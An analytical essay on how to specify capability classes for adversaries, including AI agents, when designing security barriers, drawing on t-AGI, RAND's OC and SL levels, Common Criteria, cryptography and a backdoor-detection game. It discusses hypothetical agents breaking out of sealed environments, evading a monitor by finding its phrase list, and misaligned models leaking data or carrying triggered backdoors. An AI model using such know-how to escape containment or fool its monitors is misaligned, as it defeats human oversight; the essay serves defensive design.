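The AI researcher Richard Ngo measures strength in human working time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he calls a system a *t*-AGI when it does better at most cognitive tasks than most experts in the field would if they had time *t* to work on each one. A 1-second AGI can tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI can write a short article or diagnose a patient, and a 1-day AGI can develop a new app or review a scientific paper. A 1-month AGI can found a startup or write an operating system. A 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything,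 because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts.

For any fixed list of tasks, the classes are nested, because an expert with a day can do at least as well as the same expert with an hour. A system that beats the expert's day of work therefore also beats the hour of work. Ngo extends the definition to groups: a (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any *n* people who work together for time *t*. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. With two numbers the order is only partial, since nobody can say in general whether ten people with a year are stronger than ten thousand with a day.

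*t* measures the expert's time, not the machine's. A 1-hour AGI may finish an hour's work in a minute, so a supervisor who inspects its work every hour could be looking at the result of sixty such jobs. Ngo leaves computing power aside because he expects that a system able to do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computers. This simplification may be fair for forecasting, but a barrier has to withstand everything the system can do before somebody notices.

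Ngo also expects the first systems that match experts on tasks taking 100*t* to be far better than any human at tasks taking *t*. A working month is about 160 hours, so on his view a 1-month AGI would greatly outperform every human at tasks of an hour or two, such as writing a deceptive email or looking for a flaw in one file. A designer who took "1-month AGI" to mean "as good as an expert" would underestimate the adversary on short tasks.

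One reader objected that tasks that take equally long can differ too much for time to be a good measure. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a month, and working out how to design a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with a laser) might too. He expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought language models would never manage the lidar work, because the designer spends the month building concepts that aren't on the internet. Ngo accepted that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once. He predicted only that it would become able to do them closer together in time than people would otherwise expect.

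The disagreement matters for barriers because an attack often involves learning how an unfamiliar system works. If the reader is right, an AI system could match a month of an expert's work on well-documented software and still make little progress against a network that nobody has written about. A project would then have to say whether it means a month of work on a well-documented system or on an unfamiliar one.

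In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems had reached one second and were close to one minute. Researchers have since measured time horizons, which are closely related to *t*, so this scale is easier to check than a comparison with a historical team. However, each measurement covers a particular set of tasks, while Ngo's definition requires success on most cognitive tasks. Outsiders can understand "a day of an expert's work" without training if they are told which expert is meant.

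### A percentile of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by comparing them with people. An Emerging system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled human. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms all humans. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system must reach a level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, while a narrow system must reach it only on its own task.

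Google DeepMind has used this scale to limit the scope of a safety plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider general systems at the 99th percentile on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave new risks from superintelligence to future work and state that their approach need not withstand arbitrarily capable AI. They think this is acceptable because they expect general capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research. Developers' plans for supervising untrusted models also grade the AI by capability.

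The thresholds are nested, and most people know percentiles from school tests. But people can easily overestimate how rare the 99th percentile is. In a country with a million programmers, ten thousand are in the top 1%, and an intelligence service can hire from the best of them.

Placing a real system on the scale is harder. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark and do not say what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high. A 2026 follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, reports that existing efforts still lack robust comparisons with human performance.

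The larger problem for a barrier is that a general level sets a minimum for how well a system does on most tasks, while a capability class needs a maximum for how well it does on the tasks an attack involves. Morris and colleagues say explicitly that a Competent general system may be Superhuman at some things. A tester can show that a system has not reached a level just by finding ordinary tasks it does badly, which is no reason to think it is bad at breaking into computers. The claim that a barrier "holds against Competent AGI" therefore puts little limit on how skilled the attacker may be.

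In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade an agent's generality by the range of tasks it has mastered. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, they objected to treating agents as simply narrow or general. Their scale describes breadth better than a binary label does, but an attacker may need only two or three skills. Morris and colleagues separately recommend that developers publish the levels a model reaches on different tasks. This is more useful here, because a designer could then check the level for programming or persuasion and ignore the overall grade.

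### What a comparison with people leaves out

All of these scales except the ladder of designs compare an AI system with people, but an AI system can be stronger in ways that have no human equivalent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, described here from *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

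*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a human brain and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Even at 100 times human speed, Amodei's upper figure, an adversary can do 100 hours' worth of human thinking, or two and a half working weeks, between hourly checks of the security logs. Speed helps only with thinking, however. Amodei notes that the physical world and slower software may hold a fast system back. A login page that accepts five guesses an hour limits a fast adversary as much as a slow one.

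AI adversaries also multiply differently from human ones. Bostrom pointed out in an earlier text that people take decades to train, whereas each copy of an artificial mind can start with everything its predecessors learned. Copies may also share goals and memories, so the perfect coordination in MadHatter's rule may be a fair approximation for a thousand copies of one model, even though it is absurd for Houdini and Hitler.

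Extra copies do less than extra speed when steps have to follow one another. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who runs at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once are only a little quicker than one. For a larger job, suppose an expert would need 1,000 hours, of which 200 are for steps that must come in order, while any number of workers can share the other 800. If *n* copies work at *s* times human speed and communication costs nothing, the job takes

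(200 + 800/*n*) / *s* hours.

A thousand copies at human speed need 200.8 hours. A single copy at 100 times human speed needs ten.

Real groups do worse than the formula because communication takes time and effort. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* claimed, from his own counts, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and he blamed poor organisation. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Either explanation is a reason not to assume that 50 million geniuses achieve 50 million times as much as one. Human teams also benefit from having members who know different things and make different mistakes, an advantage that copies of a single model may lack.

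Human comparisons are least informative about quality. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, outperforms the world's leading scientists at that task. Shah and colleagues describe its intuitive understanding of proteins as far beyond any human's. No list of historical people would lead a designer to think of such an ability. Percentiles stop at 100, so they cannot distinguish a system slightly better than the best person from one that is far better. Morris and colleagues' Superhuman level covers everything above the human range, including abilities that no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals.

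Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so the distinction would be temporary. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) called this "an odd conclusion", at least for a mind that is merely faster. The disagreement matters much less for a barrier that has to hold for a week than for one that has to hold for ten years.

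### One agent on four scales

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of an AI agent, each at 50 times human speed, to maintain its software. Testers have found that the agent does about as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and beats most experts only when they have an hour or less. It is in the top 1% of programmers, and it finds security flaws better than anyone the testers could recruit. It loses track of jobs that would take an expert longer than a day. The company keeps the agents in a sealed environment, and estimates that a skilled human attacker would need 200 hours to break out of it.

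| Scale | How the project might word the class | What a designer might conclude about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Historical team | "Alan Turing, with modern knowledge" | It fails, because Turing could work on the problem for weeks |
| Type of machine | "A neural network that writes and runs its own code" | Nothing definite, because the type does not determine the skill |
| Expert time | "A 1-hour AGI" | It holds, because breaking out takes 200 times as long |
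| Performance band | "A Competent AGI" | It holds, if the median professional could not break out |

The right conclusion depends on whether the 200 hours of work can be split up. If it divides into 200 independent one-hour jobs, the copies can finish them all at once in 72 seconds. If the jobs have to be done in order but each copy can leave adequate notes for the next, they need four hours. If the work requires keeping the whole problem in mind throughout, the agents may never get out. The company shouldn't count on that, since Ngo thinks people can almost always break up long projects so that no part needs the full context.

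None of the four wordings includes the deciding facts, which are the number of copies, their speed and their unusual skill at finding flaws. The company could instead write: "up to 200 cooperating copies, each working at 50 times human speed, better than any human at finding software flaws, and able to complete tasks that take an expert up to a day." This is harder to remember than Turing, but a tester can check every part of it, and the company can see which parts have changed when it installs a new model.

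A reference team is still useful earlier, when designers are trying to think of attacks. The type of machine is the better guide if a defence depends on a computational limit, as encryption does. For defences that depend on catching an attack in progress, the designer needs to know both how long an expert would take and how fast the machine works. Performance bands are most helpful when they are given for each skill, without an overall grade.

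## Combine money, skill, time and access into ordered classes

The wording that suits the company's 200 agents sets several separate limits on the adversary, and two such lists of limits often can't be ranked. An intruder with a large budget and no inside knowledge, for example, is neither stronger nor weaker than an employee with a password and no budget. People who write security requirements still want a ranking, because they have to say which measures a company needs first. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides one for the theft of model weights and explains enough of its reasoning for readers to follow.

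### Five classes of operation

The ranking has five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each with an upper limit on what the attacker brings to the job.

| Class and label | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
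| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, and state resources such as legal cover |
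| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, with infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Each class is defined to include all the capacities of the ones below it, but the steps between classes are uneven. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, which makes the last budget a million times the first. The class numbers show only rank, so averaging them or calling OC4 twice as strong as OC2 makes no sense.

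These definitions work like MadHatter's reference teams, but they use anonymous professionals instead of Napoleon and add a budget and a deadline. An operation belongs to a class if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the people described, so the headcount is only a point of comparison. For example, one person who can do the work of ten experienced professionals with AI tools is no longer an OC2 adversary.

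RAND treats the labels as intuitive examples and says that the definition takes precedence. A label suggests a kind of organisation, but the class describes a single operation. An attack by a capable hacking group is OC2 if it has no particular target or is a low priority for the group, and OC3 if ten people work on it for months. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A company that claims to be "secure against intelligence services" hasn't said whether it means OC4 or OC5 operations, whose budgets differ by a factor of 100.

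### From attackers to defences

To find out what each class could do, RAND interviewed 32 people: six national security officials, six prominent security industry experts, 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. (The conclusion gives the total as 31, but the list adds up to 32.) RAND also compiled 38 routes a thief might take to the weights, in nine categories. It included a route if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of them reported non-public cases.

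The experts then estimated how likely a single operation would be to succeed for each route and attacker class. RAND scored this likelihood from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The estimates assume that the target is an average technology company with only the protection available to anyone. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them. The estimates also account for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

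Each final score is a rough centre of the experts' opinions, not a strict average. The researchers showed the experts tentative figures, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could argue with one another. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers disregarded anyone who called a route infeasible for a class known to have used it.

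A defence then enters the scheme at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1. One route in the human intelligence category scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 across the five classes, so the measures against it begin at SL3, the level meant to stop OC3. Another scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, and its measures begin at SL4. Applying the same rule to all 38 routes in the score table gives these totals:

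| Category | Routes | First feasible at OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | – | – | 3 | 1 | – |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | – | 1 | – | – |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Hard-to-reach data or networks | 3 | – | – | 2 | 1 | – |
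| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 3 | – | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Human intelligence | 5 | – | – | 3 | 2 | – |
| **Total** | **38** | **10** | **5** | **14** | **8** | **1** |

OC3 attackers can use 29 of the routes, but a company that stops at SL2 has planned for only 15 of them. RAND says in its text that eight routes are feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, but its table lists nine, because one physical route first becomes feasible at OC5.

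The rule determines the security level at which a defence first appears, but not how strong the defence must be. Only one attack route is new at OC5, but the number of routes on which the attacker has a better than 80% chance of success rises from nine at OC4 to 20 at OC5. The security levels therefore also reflect further rounds of consultation, partly about redundancy. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

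The cut-off is also coarse, because a score of 1 covers both a hopeless attack and one that works one time in six. If a company left ten routes undefended because each gave an attacker only a 10% chance of making progress, and those chances were independent, an attacker who tried all ten would have a 65% chance of making progress on at least one.

The resulting levels are cumulative. At SL1, a company relies mostly on the security built into modern products and cloud services. At SL2, it applies the industry's best practices throughout the company, and at SL3 it reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4, it stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, but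 only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024, it judged SL5 impossible to achieve.

Extra spending on one category of security doesn't make up for a gap in another, because attackers may be able to reach the weights through either one. A company with SL4 software security but only SL2 physical security is effectively at SL2.

### Why agreement runs out at the top

The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 can do than about what OC4 and OC5 can do. Their views varied little on ordinary digital break-ins but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and hard-to-reach data or networks, which are areas that academics study less or that fewer attackers can exploit.

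Secrecy probably explains much of the disagreement. Most advanced intruders stay undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Anyone who relies on the public record will rate OC5 too low, and people with classified experience can't show their evidence.

Experts disagreed just as widely about defences against these attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A single score can't show this disagreement, because a 3 in the OC5 column might mean that everyone thought the odds were about even, or that half the experts said 1 and the other half said 5. Most experts agreed that the odds for the AI-specific routes were unknown.

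### The same attackers with a different target

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same attackers but changes their target to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or more efficient. A valuable insight may fit into a short conversation, and copies of it exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, whereas a model's weights can fill terabytes and stay on guarded servers.

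The definitions of OC1 to OC5 and the nine categories stay the same. Five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the security levels for weights, and each includes the measures of the weight level with the same number. A company can aim for different levels for each asset, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. Many of the added measures compartmentalize knowledge. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to people who need it. ISL3 makes these compartments formal, ISL4 separates them with encryption, and ISL5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

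The list of routes grew from 38 in 2024 to 44. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six as new and 38 as inherited, but the earlier routes did not all carry over unchanged. The four categories of digital break-in shrank from 15 routes to ten, while physical access and hard-to-reach data or networks together grew from ten to 18.

The scoring changed too. Twenty experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time, rated each route as feasible or not. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. The new scores shouldn't be compared with those from 2024, because a 3 then meant that an attack would succeed about half the time, while a 3 now may mean that about half the experts thought a route feasible. The researchers also calculated gap scores, which compare the attacker's rated ability with the rated strength of the defence,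 to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated several routes as feasible even for OC1, mainly because of the defender's human and procedural failures. An amateur who could never steal terabytes of weights may still pick up an insight from a careless employee. Because the class describes only the attacker, a project has to work out the necessary defences separately for each thing it protects.

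Experts still disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered it essential. Secrecy could explain this split, but so could professional habit.

### Attackers who are strong in only one way

OC3 includes both a team of ten professionals with up to $1 million and a disgruntled employee who may have no team, no money and little skill. RAND put them together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. SL3 therefore contains the measures against both. This means RAND ranks insiders by the investment needed to stop them, rather than by their resources as it does other attackers.

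Any single scale needs a rule for ranking adversaries who are strong in different ways. If an adversary's class is the highest it reaches on any dimension, a company will spend heavily against people who are weak in every other way. If the class is an average, an insider is ranked as weak and the company omits the measures that would stop them. RAND asks readers to pick the class that fits best and adjust their security where the threat they expect differs from that class.

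Companies can end up with too little protection against insiders or more than they need. The threat model for SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 may stop professional hackers but still lose its weights to a disgruntled insider. But a company that fears only an outside syndicate has to buy an insider-threat programme along with the rest of SL3.

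The scores for OC3 are also hard to interpret. RAND says each one represents the actor in the class most able to carry out the attack, but the note under its table refers to a single arbitrary actor. Actors within OC3 can differ greatly in their ability to carry out the same attack. An employee may easily use a physical route that a foreign syndicate could hardly attempt.

A project can avoid some of this by writing the exception next to the label, as in "OC3, outsiders only" or "OC1 in money and skill, with the access of a senior researcher". The abusive husband in Anderson's example would be an OC1 adversary who knows all his wife's passwords.

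### Adding up points

Another way to combine the dimensions is to add them. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) is the official manual of an international scheme for certifying the security of products. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it needs, and the total is its attack potential. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, give the range of points for the first four:

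| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1, for less than a week | 19, for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0, for a layman | 8, for multiple experts |
| Knowledge of the product | 0, for public information | 11, for critical information |
| Window of opportunity | 0, for unlimited access | 10, for difficult access |

Suppose two attacks threaten a device that stores the keys to a model's weights. In both, the attacker takes several days, has unlimited access to the device and uses the same equipment, so equipment adds the same number of points to each. The first attack needs multiple experts but only public information. Its points for time, expertise, information and access are 1 + 8 + 0 + 0 = 9. The second needs no expertise but requires information that the maker classes as critical, so its points for the same four factors are 1 + 0 + 11 + 0 = 12.

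By these points, the second attack is harder, which is true for most people, but an engineer who already has the critical information could do it in a few days. Adding points does not account for such insiders, because the total reflects what an attack requires regardless of what a particular attacker already has. It also lets one factor compensate for another. If everything else is equal, an attack that would take a layman more than six months outranks one that would take multiple experts a few days.

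Points make disagreements easier to trace, because two evaluators who reach different totals can see which factor caused the difference. Two people who disagree about the best-fitting OC class may not be able to say why. Scheme designers can also change the factors to suit the product. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, includes the attacker's access to samples as a factor.

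The total places the attack in one of five ordered classes: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. According to guidance from FMV, the Swedish certification body, evaluators who assure resistance to Basic attackers need only report remaining weaknesses that take Enhanced-Basic potential to exploit. They would typically not notice weaknesses that require much more. Readers of such a report learn which adversary the product should withstand and which weaknesses the evaluators found just above that level.

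### An attack costs less to someone who owns the tools

RAND warns that the price of breaking a system's security, a common measure of how secure it is, misleads for states and other attackers with large existing investments. Even if a tool for running unauthorised code costs $500,000 to buy or develop, one more attack costs these attackers far less, because they build such tools routinely and use them many times.

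Reuse is not free, because each attack may expose the tool and spoil it for later operations. If *m* is the cost of carrying out one attack, *r* the chance that it exposes the tool and *V* what the tool is still worth to its owner, one more use costs

*m* + *rV*.

With invented figures of $2,000 for *m*, 1% for *r* and $500,000 for *V*, the cost is $7,000. An OC2 attacker's budget is larger than that, but the attacker doesn't have the tool.

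The OC definitions allow for this, since they limit only what an attacker spends on the specific operation and list existing infrastructure separately. A company that estimates the full price of breaking in and looks for that figure in the budget column will underrate OC4 and OC5, and perhaps a well-equipped syndicate.

Smartcard evaluators handle this problem better by scoring the work of identifying an attack separately from the work of exploiting it, as GlobalPlatform's slides show. Knowledge of the product can add as many as nine points to the first score and five to the second. An attacker who already has a working method only has to do the exploitation work, and so does everyone else once the method leaks, as EternalBlue did.

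### Placing an AI system on these scales

The company's 200 agents don't fit any of the five OC classes. If they work for one week during office hours at 50 times human speed, they do 10,000 person-weeks of work, or about 190 person-years, compared with 100 person-years for an OC4 operation. But their budget may be zero, which is below OC1, and they start with insider access, which would put them in OC3. They have no attack infrastructure, and they lose track of any job that would take an expert more than a day. The 190 person-years also overstate their strength if the steps must be done in order.

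The Common Criteria points have a similar weakness, because the score for time can fall even when the product's security hasn't changed. An attack that takes human experts seven months scores 19 points for time. An attacker working 50 times faster would finish in about four days, which scores one point, unless slower software or a person delayed the work.

The RAND studies also deal mainly with people who steal from AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that AI systems can become routes for an attack. An internal coding assistant might show restricted material to an employee who isn't cleared for it, or an outsider might poison training data so that a model leaks secrets when triggered. In these examples, the leak is either an accident or the work of a person using the AI system. The scheme for coding the workshop's discussions had a heading for misaligned AI systems that leak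 data, but none of the 44 routes involves a system that does so for its own ends. A company at SL4 therefore can't assume it could contain an AI system with OC4 abilities, although some SL4 measures, such as hardware limits on how fast data can leave, would help against both human thieves and such a system.

Much of the method still works for AI adversaries if a project changes what it measures. The project can list routes and score each one for each class of AI adversary, but it should score them from the system's position, with the permissions it already has, rather than from outside an average company. It should replace budget with computing power and any accounts or money the system can reach, and headcount with the number of copies and their speed. It should leave willingness out of the score, because nobody knows how much the risk of being caught would deter an AI system.

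Separate scores for identifying and exploiting an attack are more useful here than with smartcards, because once one copy of the AI has found a way through a barrier and can tell the others, they only need to exploit it. Neither method does much to assess attacks that join several steps. GlobalPlatform's slides describe multi-part attacks as "not really considered", and RAND scored each route in isolation, though the experts' views on how attackers combine routes did influence the security levels.

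A project can make its own classes nested by raising every limit together. These three are invented for the software company:

| Class | Copies and speed | Best relevant skill | Longest task | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One, at human speed | Typical professional | An hour | A sealed test environment |
| B | Up to 20, at 10 times human speed | Top 1% of professionals | A day | Also read the company's code |
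| C | Up to 500, at 100 times human speed | Better than any human | A month | Also change the company's code |

An agent belongs to the lowest class whose limits it doesn't exceed in any column. The 200 agents are in C because of their number, speed, skill and access, although their longest task would fit in B. This rule is cautious, because it makes the company defend against month-long projects that its agents can't yet complete. If that is too expensive, the company can write "class C, but with tasks of up to a day" and test whether the agents stay within that limit.

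## State the protection claim precisely

Once the software company has defined a class for its agents, it still has to say what its defence achieves against that class. In general, measure *M* protects against class *C* if every adversary in *C* defeats *M* with probability at most *ε* within time *T*, in a stated environment *E*. In symbols, writing *A* for an adversary:

for every *A* in *C*, P(*A* defeats *M* in *E* within *T*) ≤ *ε*.

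The word "every" makes this claim much stronger than a success rate. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the attacks in a test collection. That figure is an average over the attacks somebody happened to collect. An adversary who knows one attack the monitor misses can use it every time, with a chance of success close to 100%.

"Defeats" needs its own definition. A filter meant to keep users from learning how to make a poison might count as defeated when it lets through one useful sentence, or only when it lets through a complete recipe. *ε* could be very different in the two cases.

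The environment covers everything the claim assumes, above all what the adversary can access. In *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One*, Mohaisen and Chen (2019) criticise some research on fooling malware detectors because its attacks alter the list of numbers that a detector computes from a program, instead of the program itself. A real attacker would need access to the detector's internals to do that, and the altered numbers may not correspond to any working program. A detector that fails in this environment might do well in one where attackers can only submit files.

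### The defence comes first

The definition fixes the measure before the adversary chooses an attack. If the order were reversed, the statement would be much weaker. For every list of guesses, some password isn't on it, but this doesn't help a user who has to choose a password before the attacker writes the list.

The claim also assumes that the adversary knows the protective measure. This is Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system". A comment on *Extreme Security* illustrates it with two rules for choosing a password. The first is to pick the most memorable password that isn't on the attackers' cracking list, but an attacker who learns this rule can generate such passwords too. The second is to pick 18 random hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f). An attacker who knows this rule still faces 16¹⁸ possibilities, about 4.7 × 10²¹, which would take about 15,000 years to try at ten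 billion guesses a second.

Designers can still keep secrets under Shannon's maxim if the secrets are random and easy to replace. A company that audits one in ten of its agents' reports can publish that rule, as long as it picks the reports at random after the agents have submitted them. A monitor that searches for a confidential list of suspicious phrases relies on a weaker secret, because an agent that can read the company's code may find the list, and the company would then have to think of new phrases. If the company relies on this secret anyway, it should write "does not know the phrase list" into the capability class to make clear that the protection claim lapses if the list leaks.

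A claim that a measure withstands one class of adversary also covers the weaker classes nested within it, but never stronger ones. A measure that holds against the company's class B might also hold against the stronger class C, or it might fail immediately. The company also can't simply combine claims about classes that aren't nested. A measure may hold against outside syndicates and against disgruntled employees, but still fail when a syndicate bribes an employee.

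### What cryptography gains from a limit

The one-time pad is a kind of encryption that keeps a message secret no matter how much computing power the adversary has. The sender and receiver share a key, which is a secret random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, and the receiver reverses this with the same key. An eavesdropper who tries every key will produce every possible message of that length, with no sign of which is the real one. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security, because the intercepted text contains no information about the message except its length.

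The drawback is that the key must be as long as the message and can be used only once. To send a terabyte of model weights this way, a company would first have to deliver a terabyte of key by some other secure route. If it encrypts two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can combine the intercepted texts so that the key cancels out. The guarantee also covers only secrecy. An attacker who can alter the traffic can flip any bit of the message by flipping the same bit of the encrypted text, even without being able to read the message.

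Everyday encryption uses a short key and offers computational security, which holds only against adversaries with limited computing power. An attacker who can test 10¹⁸ keys a second could try all 2⁵⁶ (about 7.2 × 10¹⁶) values of a 56-bit key in 0.07 seconds. Trying all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) values of a 128-bit key would take the same attacker about 10¹³ years, several hundred times the age of the universe. The 128-bit key is little more than twice as long, but each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

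We can use these figures to state a protection claim. In a year, this attacker can test about 3 × 10²⁵ keys, so the chance of finding a particular 128-bit key is about 10⁻¹³. The claim must also assume that the attacker has no method much better than trying keys. Nobody has proved this for the ciphers in everyday use, but cryptographers believe it because many capable people have spent decades looking for a better method. Few AI safety measures have withstood a comparable search for weaknesses.

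### Many attempts

*ε* is the chance of defeat over the whole of *T*, but a test often measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is 1%, the adversary has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 99.996% chance in 1,000. To keep that chance to 5% over 1,000 attempts, the designer must reduce *p* to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

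It may be easier to limit the number of attempts. Suppose *p* stays at 1%, but the company notices one in five of the unsuccessful attempts and then shuts the system down for good. The chance that the adversary ever succeeds is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8%,

however long it keeps trying.

The chance that at least one attack gets through depends on how correlated the filter's failures are. At one extreme, there might be a 1% chance that a filter has a flaw that lets every attack through, and a 99% chance that it blocks them all. A thousand attempts against this filter have the same 1% chance of producing a success as one attempt. Most real filters are probably somewhere between this extreme and fully independent failures, because an attack that failed once will often fail again, while a new kind of attack has a separate chance of succeeding.

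A designer who doesn't know how the failures are correlated can use *np*, the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, as an upper bound on the chance that at least one succeeds. An adversary may learn from earlier attempts, so *p* has to be high enough to cover the later ones.

Correlated failures make layers of defence less useful, because a second layer adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the first. A company that finds its filter always fails on the same few inputs can worry less about repeated attempts with other inputs, but it shouldn't expect much from a second filter of the same kind.

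### Detecting a backdoor

Limits on computing power can also determine whether a defence is possible in alignment research. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game about backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a secret input called the trigger. The models in the game are functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function *f* from an agreed family and a probability distribution over inputs.
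2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a function *f*\* from the same family. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a small share *s* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the suspicious input because detecting a backdoor can be impossible without it. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Goldwasser and others that a defender who has only the model cannot detect some backdoors.

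The attacker's main restriction is that the method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker also has to commit to *f* before the trigger is drawn, which rules out the following trick. Suppose each function in a family answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all the others. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an *f* that answers 1 on the trigger and an *f*\* that answers 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function with one random special input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was *f* or *f*\*.

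If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on *s* and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family of functions. The VC dimension measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best chance of winning falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to *s* times the VC dimension, but it is never below one half, because the defender can always guess. The defence is therefore reliable when *s* is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

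To achieve this, the defender predicts the function's output on the suspicious input from its outputs on a random sample of other inputs. If the prediction differs from the actual output, the defender reports a backdoor. A prediction can be wrong because the sample included an input that the attacker had altered. The defender can make such errors negligible by repeating the prediction with fresh samples and taking a majority vote. But some inputs are hard to predict from almost any sample, and voting doesn't help with those. Using the constants in the proof sketch, with a VC dimension of 1,000 and *s* at one in a million, the defender would lose at most about 1.5% of games.

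This method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defences that run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. They show that such a defence exists for every family that a program can learn from examples in polynomial time.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Few random inputs need many tests, so if a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger tends to need unusually many. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once and count the tests.

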